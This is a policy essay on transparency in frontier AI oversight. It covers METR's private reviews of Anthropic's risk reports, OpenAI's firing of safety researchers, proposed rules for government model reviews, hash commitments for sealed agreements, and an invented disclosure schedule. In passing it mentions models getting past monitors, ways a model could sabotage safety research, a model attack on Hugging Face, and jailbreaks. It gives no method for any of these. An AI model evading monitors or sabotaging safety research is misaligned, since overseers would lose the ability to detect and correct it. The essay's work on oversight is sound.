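Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it can remove. METR is protected by its right to reveal what access it actually had. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but unlike Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, it can publish.

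METR's October review of one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what private access can add. METR wrote it under the older, more restrictive terms. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

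The private version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour by models and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers considered the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, and raised their estimate of the risk from two ways a model could sabotage safety research. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld, and that it have people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps.

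The redactions had therefore made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was. This may not have been intentional, since a detailed account of how a model got past a monitor could be dangerous to publish. But readers who assumed the hidden evidence resembled the visible evidence would have been too confident in the monitoring. METR corrected this without publishing the examples, but it could not give readers enough information to judge how much weaker the monitoring was than it had appeared.

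A second comparison concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published statement was consistent with the estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

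Reviewers can also find mistakes in evidence that a company shares willingly. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but it based this partly on later evidence and considered the report's own evidence inadequate. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see both what the company had first submitted and the corrected version.

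Private reviewers can also struggle to explain what was withheld. In its November assessment, METR reported that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a good minimum for any reviewer, but the company still limits how specific each entry can be.

Financial dependence can also compromise a reviewer. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, though it would prefer a pooled or government fund. It has discussed with METR and other nonprofits whether they would fund some of the trial work themselves. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on the company financially, so a reviewer should publish who pays it and what share of its income that is.

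Cotra thinks outside evaluators can be valuable but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more developed than it is. Without settled tests, more than one team should see the same private evidence. Anthropic hopes to eventually give several evaluators its highest level of access and have each publish its own analysis.

### Whether staff can talk to reviewers

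Reviewers depend on employees to tell them which documents to request and what those documents leave out. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that was partly about this kind of conversation.

OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not publish details of what they had done. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

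The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts and Balesni's view that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

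Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee can discuss safety with an approved reviewer and still disclose something the reviewer was not permitted to see. A company can use a broad confidentiality policy to punish an employee for sharing unwelcome information. OpenAI could not prove its case in public without describing the sensitive information, and the researchers could not disprove the allegation without its details, which they say they never received.

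The effect on other staff may not depend on who is right. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned of a chilling effect on employees. Someone who knows only that a colleague lost a job over contact with METR may answer its questions narrowly. METR would then receive less information without knowing it, and its report might look as thorough as before.

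California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with power to act, but it does not cover reports to a private evaluator. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. This helps, but employees would be safer with a written rule that lists the few forbidden subjects and permits everything else. An agreement could also require the company to notify the regulator before it disciplines anyone over contact with a reviewer. The regulator could then read the disputed material without making it public.

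### Rules for the government's decisions

Access for reviewers does little to constrain officials. For the US review of models before release, Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant writing for Tech Policy Press, proposes publishing the procedure while the detailed tests stay classified. Officials could reach only one of five decisions:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence;
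- a restriction under a named legal power.

Each decision would include written reasons based on published standards. The developer could appeal to a different authority and would learn what it had to do to get a restriction lifted. Under this system, OpenAI would have received a document in June 2026 explaining whether GPT-5.6 was in limited deployment or a fixed delay, and why.

A closed list of five outcomes prevents officials from adding an informal sixth, but only if they stop making requests by telephone. Written reasons can also be empty, since "national security" would technically be a reason. Antitrust law goes further by requiring the government to publish the alternatives it considered, and in England and Wales a judge must give reasons for approving a deferred prosecution agreement.

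De Mooy also wants an automatic release date. If the maximum review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to hold it back and explained its use. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, which the executive order's 30-day limit does not clearly do. But an automatic date could be dangerous if a small testing team ran out of time or found a serious problem on the last day. Export controls would not help much, because they do not stop a company from selling a model to Americans. An automatic date therefore makes most sense together with a new law giving officials a short-term emergency power to stop a release.

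Published thresholds would let a developer predict whether it needs a review. De Mooy points out that export rules have long specified the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels that trigger controls, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. But it is a poor measure of danger because better algorithms and later training can add capabilities with little extra computation. De Mooy would use it only to decide which models get a closer look, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

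*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) concentrates on two other decisions, setting the classified standard and deciding which models meet it. The director of the NSA makes both, so nobody outside can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. They do depend on the government, so they may be better at finding a technical mistake than at resisting an agency that pays them.

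The federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The criteria would concern what an organisation does, such as operating critical infrastructure, so a hospital or water company could work out whether it qualifies. If more organisations qualified than could get access, officials would still have discretion, so they would need to publish how they choose.

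At a minimum, De Mooy would have the public told each year how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, with prompt notice of any restriction. Congress would get an unclassified summary. Officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and after repeated failures the programme would go back to Congress for renewal. The pending AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

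Aggregate figures can reveal a pattern even when they hide a bad decision. If half of one company's reviews took two days and every review of its competitors took 30, people would know to ask about the difference.

### Proving that nobody changed a sealed agreement

When the parties insist on keeping a term secret for a while, a cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check later that the text they receive is the original. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a very different string.

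The procedure has five steps:

1. The parties save the signed agreement as a file, T.
2. They generate a long random string, r, and keep it with the agreement.
3. They join the two and compute C = H(r ‖ T), where H is the hash function and ‖ means putting one after the other.
4. They publish C with the date, and keep r and T secret.
5. When the secrecy ends, they publish r and T. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with C.

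The random string, r, prevents guessing. Suppose the only unknown in an agreement is the percentage of simulated attacks at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Without r, an outsider could write out the agreement with every whole number from 0 to 100, hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. If r has 256 random bits, the outsider would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible strings with each version, which is impossible.

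The parties also cannot swap in a better-looking agreement later. They would need two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, and the best known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A commitment is useful even while the text is secret. Officials could give r and T in confidence to a congressional committee and to reviewers, who could each check that their copy matches the published C. If everyone's copy matches, officials have not shown Congress a stricter version than the one the company signed. The White House could have published a hash of its review framework on July 31, 2026. If a court later released the seven-page framework, readers could confirm that it was the July text.

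The parties can also hash each clause separately with its own random string. They could then reveal a reporting deadline after a month and a test threshold after a year.

None of this proves that the terms were good or that the company kept them. Even an agreement that required nothing would produce a valid hash. The parties could also make a second, unpublished agreement, lose r, or refuse to reveal it. Or they could publish hashes of several different agreements and later open only the one that makes them look best. A public register should therefore list every agreement and amendment by number, with a date for opening each sealed part, and an inspector general or court should hold a copy of r.

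### A disclosure schedule for one release agreement

Suppose a developer called Alder agrees with a government testing agency on conditions for releasing a model, A1. The company, terms and numbers are invented. The agency gets everything the reviewers and the public get.

| Clause | The public, at signing or as events happen | Cleared reviewers also get | The agency also gets | What the public gets later |
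|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The document contains every promise between the parties | Full text | Correspondence from the negotiations | Nothing more | Nothing remains |
| 2. Alder provides A1 at least 30 days before release | Full text, and the dates on which testing began and ended | The test plan and results | A version with safeguards removed, and the test questions | Questions, once no tester uses them |
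| 3. Alder does not release A1 if it completes more than a set share of simulated attacks | The type of test, whether A1 passed, and a hash of the threshold | The threshold and A1's score | Full logs | The threshold, the random string and the score, after 12 months |
| 4. Alder repairs any severe jailbreak within five working days | Full text, the definition of "severe", and a monthly count of repairs on time and late | A description of each flaw and the reasons for its grade | The working method | A description, 30 days after the repair |
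| 5. Alder reports serious misuse within 72 hours | Full text, the definition of "serious", and the number of reports each quarter | Case summaries | Full reports, including account details | Anonymised cases, once a year |
| 6. Selected partners get A1 two weeks early | The criteria, and how many organisations applied and were successful in each sector | Names, and the reasons for each decision | Alder's customer list | Partners' names at general release, unless one shows a specific security risk |
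| 7. An outside reviewer can interview any employee | The reviewer's name and funding, and the subjects Alder can redact | Documents and interviews | The unredacted review | The review, with a list of redactions |
| 8. The agency announces any breach within ten working days of finding it | The clause, the finding and the agency's response | The evidence | Alder's confidential reply | The evidence, when it no longer helps attackers |
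| 9. The agreement ends after 12 months unless the parties renew it | Full text, and the reasons for any renewal | Drafts of the new terms | Nothing more | Nothing remains |

Suppose an outside researcher reports a severe jailbreak to Alder, which repairs it on the eighth working day, three days after the clause 4 deadline. The agency has had the working jailbreak method since the first day, so it can test the repair. The reviewers check whether Alder graded the flaw correctly, because a company could avoid the deadline by calling a severe flaw moderate. The next monthly count includes one late repair. Within ten working days of finding the breach, the agency announces that Alder broke clause 4 and says what it did in response. Thirty days after the repair, a description of the flaw becomes public, so other developers can check their models for it.

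Even if Alder has not repaired the flaw, the announcement still has to go out, because otherwise the worst breaches would stay secret longest. Attackers would then learn that A1 has a severe flaw, though not where it is. The agency could postpone the announcement once, by up to 30 days, if it recorded the postponement in the public register under the agreement's number. Readers would then know that the agency was withholding something about Alder and the deadline for disclosing it.
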